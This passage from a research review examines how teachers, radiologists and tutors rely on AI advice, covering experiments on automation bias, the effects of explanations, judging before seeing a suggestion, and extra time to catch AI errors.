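Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a review that AI agents carry out and update. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People using generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few tested the AI alone. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

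These averages depend partly on how researchers designed the experiments. About 85% of the results in the 2024 review came from tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, so the averages are weaker evidence about judgments on a scale from 0 to 1.

Participants also seldom learned whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 review and found that only 10 of its 74 papers included such feedback. The difference in performance between the person and AI together and the better of the two alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. This contrast is uncertain, and because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, other differences between them could explain it.

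Combining human and AI judgments can improve accuracy when nobody has to decide how far to trust the advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on research that pooled over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than humans or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors. In ordinary use, the problem may therefore be how people combine the information, which an experiment with radiologists examined directly.

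### Why radiologists gained nothing from accurate advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Five chest specialists supplied the reference standard.

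The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%. A good combination of the radiologists' own estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone.

The average combined gains and losses in accuracy. Advice improved accuracy when the AI estimated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI's estimate was uncertain. Advice also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had been confident that there was no disease less accurate.

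Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the researchers' model, someone who used all the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists gave 0.26 to the AI's and 0.88 to their own, so an AI result that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 16 would have multiplied them by only about 2.

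Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't by itself explain the harm, because that moves a judgment in the right direction but not far enough. Radiologists also made a second mistake: they treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. When the AI's predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, but correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

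A teacher could make the same mistake with a mastery estimate. Suppose 40% of students have mastered factoring. From one student's answers, the teacher estimates the probability of mastery at 0.80, and the model estimates it at 0.60. A teacher who treats the model's figure as new evidence will raise the judgment to 0.90, because 0.60 is above 0.40. But the model reached a lower figure from the same answers, which is normally a reason to lower the judgment. The weighting formula can't produce this error, because its result is always between the two estimates.

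The radiologists made these mistakes even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, had shown them 50 example cases and had tested their understanding of the instructions. Telling teachers which answers a model has used may therefore not be enough to prevent similar mistakes.

Given how the radiologists used the advice, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to leave most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. This resembles the last row of the table of ordinary and unusual students, but there the teacher had to know which students were unusual, whereas the researchers could sort cases by the AI's confidence. Sorting by confidence would not catch a student who copies every answer, because the model's confidence in its estimate for that student would be very high.

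Neither the meta-analyses nor the radiology experiment was designed to study teachers. A radiologist typically reads one image of a stranger, while a teacher sees the same students for months and can check a doubtful estimate by asking another question. Teachers therefore have more private knowledge to add to the advice, but also more time to form a firm opinion before they see it.

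## When do teachers accept wrong advice or reject right advice?

Educators sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject right advice. In the largest experiment, Greek teachers saw a mark that was plainly wrong and corrected only part of the error. When the mark was too low, they corrected less of the error if they believed an AI had given the mark. In a smaller study, trained tutors rejected nearly a fifth of an AI's correct verdicts and accepted about 70% of its wrong ones. The first study was about grading and the second about praise from tutors, so neither directly measured how teachers treat mastery estimates.

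Average accuracy doesn't show how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time will score 80% without ever judging the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the stricter standard of whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To test this, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong, and they often create such cases on purpose.

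### A false mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report an online experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's five answers in the teacher's own subject, with a list of which were right and which were wrong. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave the mark they thought it deserved.

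The mark of 5 was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four right answers, worth 8, so the mark was three points too harsh. The others saw work with one right answer, worth 2, so it was three points too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the mark. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, in either direction.

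| Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (false mark too harsh) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| 2 (false mark too lenient) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made teachers' errors larger. Both groups saw the same work and the same mark, and only the label differed, so this is a fairly clear example of automation bias.

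Goulas and colleagues describe the effect as 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384. Without adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics, the difference between the two averages is 0.200, or 14%. Either figure is defensible, but both are small compared with the error that remained under both labels. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, so the AI label did not cause most of the 1.6-point gap among teachers who saw it.

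### Did the direction of the error matter?

When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Under the AI label, teachers were still 1.8 points away from the fair mark on average, further off than when the AI's mark was harsh. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, nevertheless writes that they returned the inflated mark to its fair level.

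The confidence interval for lenient marks is also wide. It includes 0.300, so the label may have had the same effect on these marks as on harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues report that, in a combined analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. A rough check from the two published intervals, treating the estimates as independent, gives a t-value of about 1.4, which would not be significant. The evidence that the label affected harsh marks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affected harsh and lenient marks differently.

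The experiment's public registration gives another reason for caution, because it does not mention the direction of the error. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) describes a plan to compare two groups of 300 teachers by how close their marks came to the first grader's. If every mark lies between 5 and the fair mark, marks closer to the first grader's are further from the fair mark by the same amount, so the published results allow a rough version of this comparison. Averaged over both directions, the AI label had no clear effect: it moved teachers about 0.10 points closer to the false mark, with a standard error of about 0.14. However, part of the registration is not public, so the researchers may have planned the split by direction from the start.

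The researchers also kept the suggested mark at 5 and varied the number of right answers, so the harsh marks all went to strong students and the lenient ones to weak students. Teachers may dislike giving a student 2 out of 10, regardless of who suggested the 5.

### How strongly did the false mark pull?

The experiment can't show this, because no group graded the work without a suggested mark. If no teacher went above 8 in the harsh case, the average marks were 6.62 under the colleague label and 6.42 under the AI label. If these teachers would have given 8 on their own, they moved 46% of the way toward a colleague's mark and 53% toward an AI's. But some teachers are strict, and the group might have averaged 7 without a suggested mark, which would make the shares only 19% and 29%.

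Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, citing clusters of marks at the "benchmark" grade. But elsewhere they define the benchmark as the fair grade, so a cluster there would show that many teachers had corrected the suggested mark rather than anchored on it.

The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), that would fill the gap. They plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers and compare no suggestion, an AI suggestion, and an AI suggestion with a short explanation. For some of the work, they will also vary whether the suggestion is right, to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

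The task was unusually easy because the five answers were marked right or wrong, and a teacher could find the fair mark by counting. The results therefore show deference more than difficulty in spotting an error. A teacher who doubts a low mastery estimate for factoring has no such list and has to weigh a few ambiguous answers. That uncertainty might lead them to rely on the estimate or to examine the student's work more closely. Nobody has tested whether the result for harsh marks carries over to mastery estimates. If it did, teachers would be slow to correct estimates that are too low, and some students would practise skills they already have.

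The teachers in the sample were also older and more educated than Greek teachers in general. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 nationally, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% nationally.

### Which teachers deferred most?

For harsh marks, the AI label had a significant effect in some groups of teachers:

| Group | Extra gap under the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.533 |
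| Teachers confident with technology | 0.486 |
| Teachers under 51 | 0.463 |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 |

The effect was small and not significant among science and mathematics teachers, less confident users of technology, older teachers, and teachers with only a bachelor's degree. It did not vary significantly with gender or years of teaching. The label had no significant effect on lenient marks in any group.

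Goulas and colleagues warn that some confidence intervals overlap, such as those for younger and older teachers, so the differences between groups should be interpreted cautiously, as with XIA. The researchers also examined many characteristics, and with enough comparisons some differences will appear by chance.

The subgroup figures don't support the claim in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a university account of the research, that younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Each figure is the difference between the two labels within one group, so the effect among younger teachers could be large because they corrected harsh colleagues especially well. Finding out who deferred most to the AI would require comparing the groups' gaps under the AI label alone.

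Goulas and colleagues suggest, based on the humanities result, that AI advice has more influence where the criteria are ambiguous. This is plausible in general, but the experiment gives it little support. The humanities teachers had the same kind of list as everyone else, so their fair mark was no more ambiguous than a mathematics teacher's. Teachers also chose their subjects long before the experiment, so literature teachers may differ from physics teachers in many other ways.

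### Does a strict AI seem more competent?

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the first mark from −5 to +5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues conclude that perceived ability explains 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks (0.218 of 0.300 points) and perceived responsibility nearly half. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. Megalokonomou says in the Monash account that people take an AI's strictness as competence.

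The reported ratings don't fit this explanation well. In one passage, Goulas and colleagues write that teachers rated the grader as more competent when a harsh mark was labeled as AI. But elsewhere they write that teachers rated human graders as more competent than AI for both harsh and lenient marks, though the gap was smaller for harsh ones. Megalokonomou also told Dolan that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague.

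The arithmetic shows why this matters. The part of an effect that runs through a rating is a product:

indirect effect = (change in the rating caused by the label) × (change in the gap per point of rating)

Suppose teachers leave more of a harsh mark in place when they think the grader is able, so the second factor is positive. If the AI label lowers the ability rating, the first factor is negative and so is the product, which means the label should have narrowed the gap. The researchers found a negative figure for lenient marks (−0.285) but a positive one for harsh marks (+0.218). Adjusting for teachers' characteristics might reverse a small difference in ratings, but an explanation that depends on such a reversal is fragile.

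Another passage reports that teachers rated a colleague differently depending on whether the colleague was harsh or lenient, but rated the AI the same either way. Strictness therefore did not make the AI look more competent. Harshness may instead have lowered the colleague's standing, making teachers readier to overrule a harsh colleague than an equally harsh AI.

Another problem is that teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so those who had barely changed the 5 had a reason to rate the grader as able. Goulas and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. Researchers could test the explanation by telling a randomly chosen half of the teachers that the AI has a good record and the other half that it has a poor one.

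### Tutors and the AI's verdicts on praise

The Greek teachers never saw a correct suggestion, so their experiment could not measure under-reliance. In a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Chen and colleagues measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. Trained tutors and online participants judged praise with the help of GPT-4's verdicts, which were right in 16 of every 20 cases.

Participants saw the verdict in four forms: alone, with the important words in the praise highlighted, with written reasons, and with both. Chen and colleagues counted a participant's wrong answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong, and as under-reliance if the AI was right.

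| | Tutors: wrong when AI wrong | Online: wrong when AI wrong | Tutors: wrong when AI right | Online: wrong when AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and both | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

The first row, where people saw no AI verdict, is the baseline for the others. These people were still wrong in about half of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, so most of the "over-reliance" in the lower rows is ordinary error on difficult cases rather than an effect of the advice. The first row also shows that people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, which limits how much either can correct the other.

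The advice itself accounts for the change from the first row. With AI support of any kind, tutors' average error rate rose from 52% to 70% where the AI was wrong and fell from 25% to 18% where it was right. Online participants' error rate rose from 54% to 80% where the AI was wrong and fell from 22% to 11% where it was right.

These changes suggest that people were poor at telling good advice from bad. When the AI was right, the tutors had been wrong on their own in 25% of cases, and the advice corrected 28% of those errors. When the AI was wrong, the tutors had been right on their own in 48% of cases, and the advice led them to get 37% of those cases wrong. Among the online participants, right advice corrected 52% of errors, and wrong advice turned 56% of correct answers into errors. In both groups, wrong advice changed answers at least as readily as right advice did.

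Accuracy still rose because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. In every 20 cases, tutors who saw only the verdict made about 0.6 more errors on the four that the AI got wrong, but about 0.7 fewer on the sixteen it got right. If they had followed a less accurate AI in the same way, its advice would have stopped helping once its accuracy fell below about 76%. For the online participants, the break-even point is about 71%.

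Two features of the design may have encouraged people to trust the AI. Its first five verdicts in every condition were correct, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence early. Three of its four errors in each set of 20 were rejections of good praise, and only one was an approval of bad praise. Participants who over-relied on the AI were therefore mostly accepting verdicts that were too harsh, as in the Greek result, but Chen and colleagues did not report the two kinds of error separately.

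### Written reasons made people follow the AI more

Written reasons significantly reduced under-reliance (rejecting right advice) and significantly increased over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), with p = 0.004 for each. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Every participant worked under every condition, in an order the researchers varied, so differences between participants can't explain this result.

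When the AI gave reasons as well as a verdict, the tutors' error rate rose from 66% to 75% where the AI was wrong and fell from 21% to 16% where it was right. Per 20 cases, that is about 0.4 more errors from accepting wrong verdicts and 0.8 fewer from rejecting right ones. Neither form of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, so the small net gain may be due to chance. The reasons seem to have made the verdict more persuasive without helping tutors see when it was wrong.

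Explanations also slowed people down. After removing extreme values, Chen and colleagues found that tutors spent about 6 seconds on a case when the AI gave only a verdict, slightly less than without AI, and 10 to 12 seconds when it added an explanation. The online participants slowed down by a similar amount. People evidently read the explanations, so ignoring them doesn't fully explain why they failed to catch wrong verdicts.

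### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In the study of praise, tutors with AI support rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than online participants did (30% against 20%), but also more of its correct ones (18% against 11%). Chen and colleagues interpret this as expert under-reliance, in which tutors trusted their own expertise and missed gains that novices made by following the AI.

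"Expert" may be too strong a word for the tutors. They had been trained to tutor, but they were 22 years old on average and, without AI, slightly less accurate than the online participants. The two groups also differed in age and in how the researchers had recruited them, so the comparison can't establish that experience is why one group followed the AI less than the other.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), an earlier pilot in China, compared ten trainee teachers with five experienced teachers of English. They graded 50 school essays, then saw an AI's scores, confidence levels and explanations and could revise their scores. The researchers measured agreement with the essays' official scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

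| | Alone | After seeing the AI's scores | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The trainees improved significantly, but they would have done better by copying the AI. The experienced teachers ended up more accurate than the AI, which suggests that they kept some of their own good judgments while accepting some of its corrections. However, there were only five of them, and their improvement was not significant (p = 0.13). Both groups may also have improved because they were seeing the essays for a second time, and no group rescored the essays without the AI's scores.

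Experience may therefore help when it makes people better at the task itself. The experienced graders were much more accurate than the trainees to begin with. The tutors were no more accurate than the online participants to begin with, and following the AI less added more errors than it prevented. In every 20 cases, they made about 0.4 fewer errors than the online participants where the AI was wrong, but about 1.2 more where it was right. In Greece, years of teaching made no clear difference, but the task there was only to count right answers, which new teachers can do as well as experienced ones.

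### Reliance in a real course

Experiments that plant errors may exaggerate or understate the problem, because participants know that nothing depends on their answers. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary work, though at a university. Eleven teaching assistants in an American economics course used an AI tool while commenting on students' essays. The AI judged whether an essay met each item in the marking scheme, and the teaching assistant could reverse any judgment with a click.

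The assistants' final judgments matched the AI's in 88.7% of cases. An expert separately judged 60 essays on 35 items each and agreed with the AI 84.6% of the time. Together, these figures imply some over-reliance. The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgments, but about 15.4% were wrong by the expert's standard. Even if every change was correct, more than a quarter of the AI's errors remained, and the share was higher if some changes were mistakes.

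This rough estimate assumes that the AI was about as accurate on the expert's sample as on the essays the assistants marked, and that the one expert was always right. It also doesn't distinguish over-reliance from shared error, because an assistant working alone might have missed the same things. But scores varied less between assistants when they used the tool, as one would expect if the AI pulled them toward the same answers.

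### Workload and the other conditions

Teachers with too much to do might accept an AI's judgment because checking it takes time, but the evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues' paper on predicting students' grades cites a 2025 survey of university instructors in which those with a higher mental load relied more on AI, as did those who described their decisions as intuitive. A survey can't show which came first. Instructors short of time may turn to AI, or people who like AI may also take on more work.

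*The impact of explainable AI on teachers trust and acceptance*, a study of 41 chemistry teachers, found that the prospect of a lighter workload influenced whether they would adopt AI tools. A teacher who adopts a tool to save time has less reason to check it, though adopting a tool is not the same as accepting its errors. Checking can also use up the time saved. Lu and colleagues found that the assistants spent as long on each essay with the AI as without it.

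None of these studies randomly gave some teachers less time than others. The table shows which of the suspected conditions researchers have actually randomised.

| Condition | What researchers found | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| AI label instead of a colleague's | Larger errors when the mark was too harsh | Yes |
| Direction of the error | Label mattered for harsh marks, not clearly for lenient ones | Yes, but together with the quality of the student's work |
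| Written reasons | More over-reliance, less under-reliance | Yes, each person worked with and without them |
| Experience | Tutors followed the AI less than online participants; no clear effect of years of teaching in Greece | No |
| Ambiguous criteria | Larger label effect among humanities teachers | No |
| Perceived competence | Conflicting statements about the ratings | No, measured after grading |
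| Workload | Instructors under more load reported more reliance | No |

### What teachers say they would do

In the interviews that preceded XIA, six of the seven teachers told Wei and colleagues that they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own view. One teacher, who habitually looked for supporting evidence, would accept the system's result only if its explanation was convincing.

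The Greek teachers were also wary of AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for its ethical acceptability. Many who added comments worried that a machine would overlook illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. Nearly half the teachers still used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, and as a group they corrected a harsh mark less when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

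The interviews and the experiment don't strictly contradict each other. The Chinese teachers described what they would do when a result conflicted with a judgment they had already made. The Greek teachers saw the false mark before grading the work, so some may never have formed a separate opinion.

Even when teachers notice that the AI disagrees with them, they can't tell from the disagreement who is wrong. In the grade-prediction experiment by Wang and colleagues, pre-service teachers trusted the AI much less when its prediction for a student differed from theirs, and they were also less confident in their own answer. They received no feedback during the task, so they lowered their trust because the AI disagreed with them, without knowing whether it had made a mistake.

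## Which ways of presenting an estimate help, and which mislead?

No experiment has yet found a way of presenting mastery estimates that reliably makes teachers judge better. Teachers trust a model more when they can see its estimate of each skill, but in the one experiment that tested this, seeing the estimates did not improve their decisions. Studies of other tasks suggest that people catch more of an AI's errors if they have more time and know which of its answers are uncertain. Explanations have helped in some tasks, but in others they made people more likely to believe the AI when it was wrong.

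### Estimates that teachers can read

Khalid and colleagues call a knowledge-tracing model interpretable if it gives an explicit estimate of a student's ability in each skill. By this definition, Bayesian knowledge tracing and performance factors analysis are interpretable, but deep knowledge tracing is not. They first tested whether a computer program makes better teaching decisions when it has such estimates.

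The program taught simulated students two skills using four tasks. Two tasks trained one skill each. The other two trained both skills, and one was easier than the other. At each step, the program chose the task that the model predicted would produce the largest gain, and it stopped when the model indicated mastery. The researchers simulated the students with a version of the Elo system, which rates chess players, so that none of the three models had a built-in advantage.

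With either interpretable model, students reached mastery after about 6 tasks, which was close to the best possible result. With deep knowledge tracing, the median was 14 tasks. In most runs with this model, the program never detected mastery, so the researchers stopped those runs at 30 tasks. In 24% of runs, the program stopped too early.

Deep knowledge tracing predicted answers slightly better than Bayesian knowledge tracing (72% correct against 70%), so poor prediction doesn't explain this gap. Part of the gap may come from how the program chose tasks. Deep knowledge tracing has no ability estimate to maximise, so the program used changes in the predicted chances of success instead, and another measure might have worked better.

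Next, 12 university-level teachers made the decisions instead of the program. Each taught nine simulated students, three with each model, without knowing which model was in use. The researchers chose space travel for camels as the subject so that nobody could draw on knowledge of real skills.

| | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Performance factors analysis | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
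| Graph of ability estimates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program: median tasks to mastery | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Teachers: median tasks to mastery | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Teachers: median tasks before stopping | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Teachers: runs stopped before mastery | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Usability rating out of 100 | about 60 | about 60 | about 50 |

The advantage of the interpretable models disappeared. Students even reached mastery slightly sooner with deep knowledge tracing than with Bayesian knowledge tracing (p = 0.047), but Khalid and colleagues used a one-sided test for this difference and had predicted the opposite result. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, so the experiment doesn't show that the graph did harm.

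The teachers nevertheless preferred the interpretable models. On a questionnaire about trust in automated systems, they reported understanding both models better than they understood deep knowledge tracing.

Khalid and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the graphs didn't help. One is that the graphs gave teachers too much information. This fits poorly with the usability ratings, which were higher with the graph, and with the decision times. The graphs slowed teachers down only slightly, and the median time per decision was just under 7.5 seconds with every model.

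Another explanation is that teachers trusted the graphs too much. The Bayesian graph tended to be too optimistic, and teachers who used it stopped too early more often. But each model had only 36 runs, so the three percentages correspond to roughly six, two and one early stops. Even if all the runs were independent, a difference as large as six against one would occur by chance about one time in ten. Overtrust also doesn't explain which tasks the teachers chose.

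The third explanation, that teachers misread the graphs, fits those choices better. With a graph, teachers less often picked the best choice, which was the harder task that trained both skills, and more often picked tasks that trained only one. Perhaps seeing a separate estimate for each skill drew their attention to whichever skill was behind, and to the task that trained it alone. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked the teachers how they interpreted the graph.

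### Explanations that let the teacher experiment

XIA's two kinds of explanation could help a teacher interpret an estimate correctly. When the teacher changes a student's answers to get a contrastive explanation, XIA re-estimates the student's proficiency while keeping each question's difficulty and other properties fixed. In the earlier example, the estimate fell from 40% to 34% when the student's only right answer moved from the first question to the second. A plain score would be one out of three in both cases, but the model gives the first question more weight.

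Seeing how a changed answer affects the estimates could help a teacher spot a mistake in the Q-matrix, the table that lists which skills each question tests. If changing the answer to an easy multiplication question moves the estimate for factoring, somebody has probably tagged that question with the wrong skill.

But a question's weight shows only how the model works. One pre-service teacher told Wei and colleagues that a student had seemed lucky, until changing the answer showed that the question "actually mattered". The student may still have been lucky, and a lucky guess distorts the estimate most on the questions with the most weight.

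The counterfactual explanation works in the other direction. The teacher enters a mastery level and sees the most likely answers. In the earlier example, a level of 34% gave three wrong answers as the most likely result. The teacher can then compare the predicted answers with the student's actual ones.

This comparison can mislead, because the most likely pattern may still be unlikely. Suppose a student at the teacher's level has a 40% chance of getting each of three questions right. The chances are then:

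- all three wrong: 0.6³ = 22%
- one particular question right and the other two wrong: 0.4 × 0.6² = 14%
- exactly one right, whichever it is: 3 × 14% = 43%

Three wrong answers is the most likely single pattern, but the student is twice as likely to get exactly one right as to get none right. A teacher who sees one right answer on the real test might conclude that the lower estimate is wrong, even though it fits the answers well. Something like this may have happened in the study. One participant had put a student's mastery at 30%, saw that XIA paired this level with only wrong answers, and began to doubt that judgment. Showing the chance of success on each question would avoid the problem.

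Participants also described benefits. One had assumed that a student hadn't reviewed the material, but after reading the explanation considered that the question might be badly designed. The same participant said the counterfactual function was a reminder that wrong answers don't always mean misunderstanding.

Others were confused. One wondered why the mastery estimate stayed at 70% when every answer was correct, and another wondered why a small change in the answers sometimes moved the estimate so much. Some thought that entering their own figure changed the model's diagnosis, but it only showed what would follow if that figure were true. Only seven people had access to these functions, and they used them in a single session, so the interviews don't show how common these problems are.

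The accuracy results from XIA can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the estimates. Of the three questionnaire scales, only the one measuring beliefs about the purpose of assessment showed a significantly larger improvement in the group with explanations than in the group with statistics (0.68 points against 0.34 on a seven-point scale).

Models without readable estimates need a separate method to explain their predictions, and these explanations may also mislead teachers. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* examined a method that ranks the kinds of information a model relies on, such as past accuracy or time since the last practice. The rankings barely changed when the researchers retrained the model, and removing the top-ranked information harmed predictions more than removing other information at random. These checks apply to the model as a whole.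 The researchers did not validate the explanations for individual students, which are what a teacher would see.

### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

An explanation can also start from what the person is likely to get wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. In one example, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates because it does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favor of pilates, including points on which resistance training is just as good.

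To produce such explanations, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's. Software then compared the two choices and kept only their differences, which a language model turned into prose.

Participants first answered five questions without AI, then 14 with the support assigned to their group, and then five more without AI. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table adjusts the later scores for how people did on the first five questions.

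| Support | Later score without AI | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the mistake people usually make | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the usual mistake scored 8 percentage points higher afterwards than those who saw ordinary reasons. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half a question on a five-question test. It's less clear that anticipating the right mistake caused the difference, because the advantage over people who saw a random alternative was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

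Buçinca and colleagues' comparison with the group that had no AI is also less reliable than it seems. They removed people who scored below 20% from the AI groups but, as they describe it, not from the no-AI group, which would make the AI groups look somewhat better.

The explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The experiment's design may partly explain this result. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative shown was also wrong, and usually worse, so comparing the two never indicated the right answer.

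A version for mastery judgments would need data on how teachers typically misjudge students. It might show that many teachers would rate a student low on factoring because of two wrong solutions, and then explain why the model's estimate is higher. Nobody appears to have tried this with teachers.

### Should the teacher judge first?

A teacher who sees the estimate before looking at the student's work may never form an independent opinion. Suppose the estimate pulls the teacher's first impression 30% of the way toward it, without the teacher noticing. If the teacher then deliberately settles halfway between that impression and the estimate, the total weight on the advice is

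1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.65

instead of the intended 0.50. For the unusual students in the earlier example, whom the model judges badly, this extra weight raises the typical error from 0.25 to 0.29. For ordinary students, it lowers the error slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11.

The most relevant experiment, a grade-prediction study by Wang and colleagues, found no clear benefit from having teachers judge before seeing the AI's prediction, although this order should keep the prediction from influencing them without their noticing. In the study, 29 pre-service teachers saw the prediction first and 30 judged first. The table shows their average errors in grade points and their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

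| | AI first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Error when teacher and AI agreed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error when they disagreed | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Confidence when they agreed | 5.93 | 5.68 |
| Confidence when they disagreed | 5.94 | 5.26 |

When teachers disagreed with the AI, errors were smaller if the teachers had judged first, but the difference was not significant. The disagreements may also not be comparable between the two groups. Teachers who see the AI's answer first may accept it when they would otherwise have disagreed, so the remaining disagreements could involve different students in each group.

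Wang and colleagues also excluded outlying errors, leaving errors of 0 to 4 points. If a bad AI prediction had caused some teachers to make large errors, those errors were the most likely to be excluded. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small errors than about large ones.

No group worked without AI, but the teachers who judged first made unaided predictions. The paper doesn't report how these compared with their revised predictions, which would have shown whether the advice helped.

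Judging first significantly lowered teachers' confidence, but some of the lost confidence may have been unjustified. In one of the analyses by Wang and colleagues, higher confidence went with larger errors. Teachers will probably still like this order less. In the exercise experiment, people who had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw the usual mistake from the start.

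Those people also accepted as many wrong suggestions as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier research, in which making a decision first reduced over-reliance. They suggest that their explanations were unusually persuasive because they were direct arguments against the answer the person had just given. A mastery tool could have the same effect if teachers enter their judgment first and then see an explanation of why it is wrong.

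### Time to disagree

People who see the AI's answer first may still be able to move away from it if they have time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online participants, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. The student records came from the same public dataset that Wang and colleagues later used.

After 15 practice cases that showed the correct answers, participants judged 36 students and saw the AI's prediction each time. The researchers reversed eight predictions that had been correct. They also varied how long each case stayed on screen, from 10 to 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early.

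Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI on only about 10% of the other cases, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped people catch errors without making them disagree more in general. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the published confidence interval for the effect of the extra 15 seconds runs from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

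The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which gave them good reason to rely on it, but only 58% of the predictions they saw during the test were correct.

Teachers can't spend longer on every estimate, so a second experiment gave its 479 participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One group also saw a label showing whether confidence was low or high. All participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, including study time, much as a teacher knows things that a mastery model does not.

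| | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| More time for random cases | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More time when the AI was unsure, with label | 43.8% | 61.9% |

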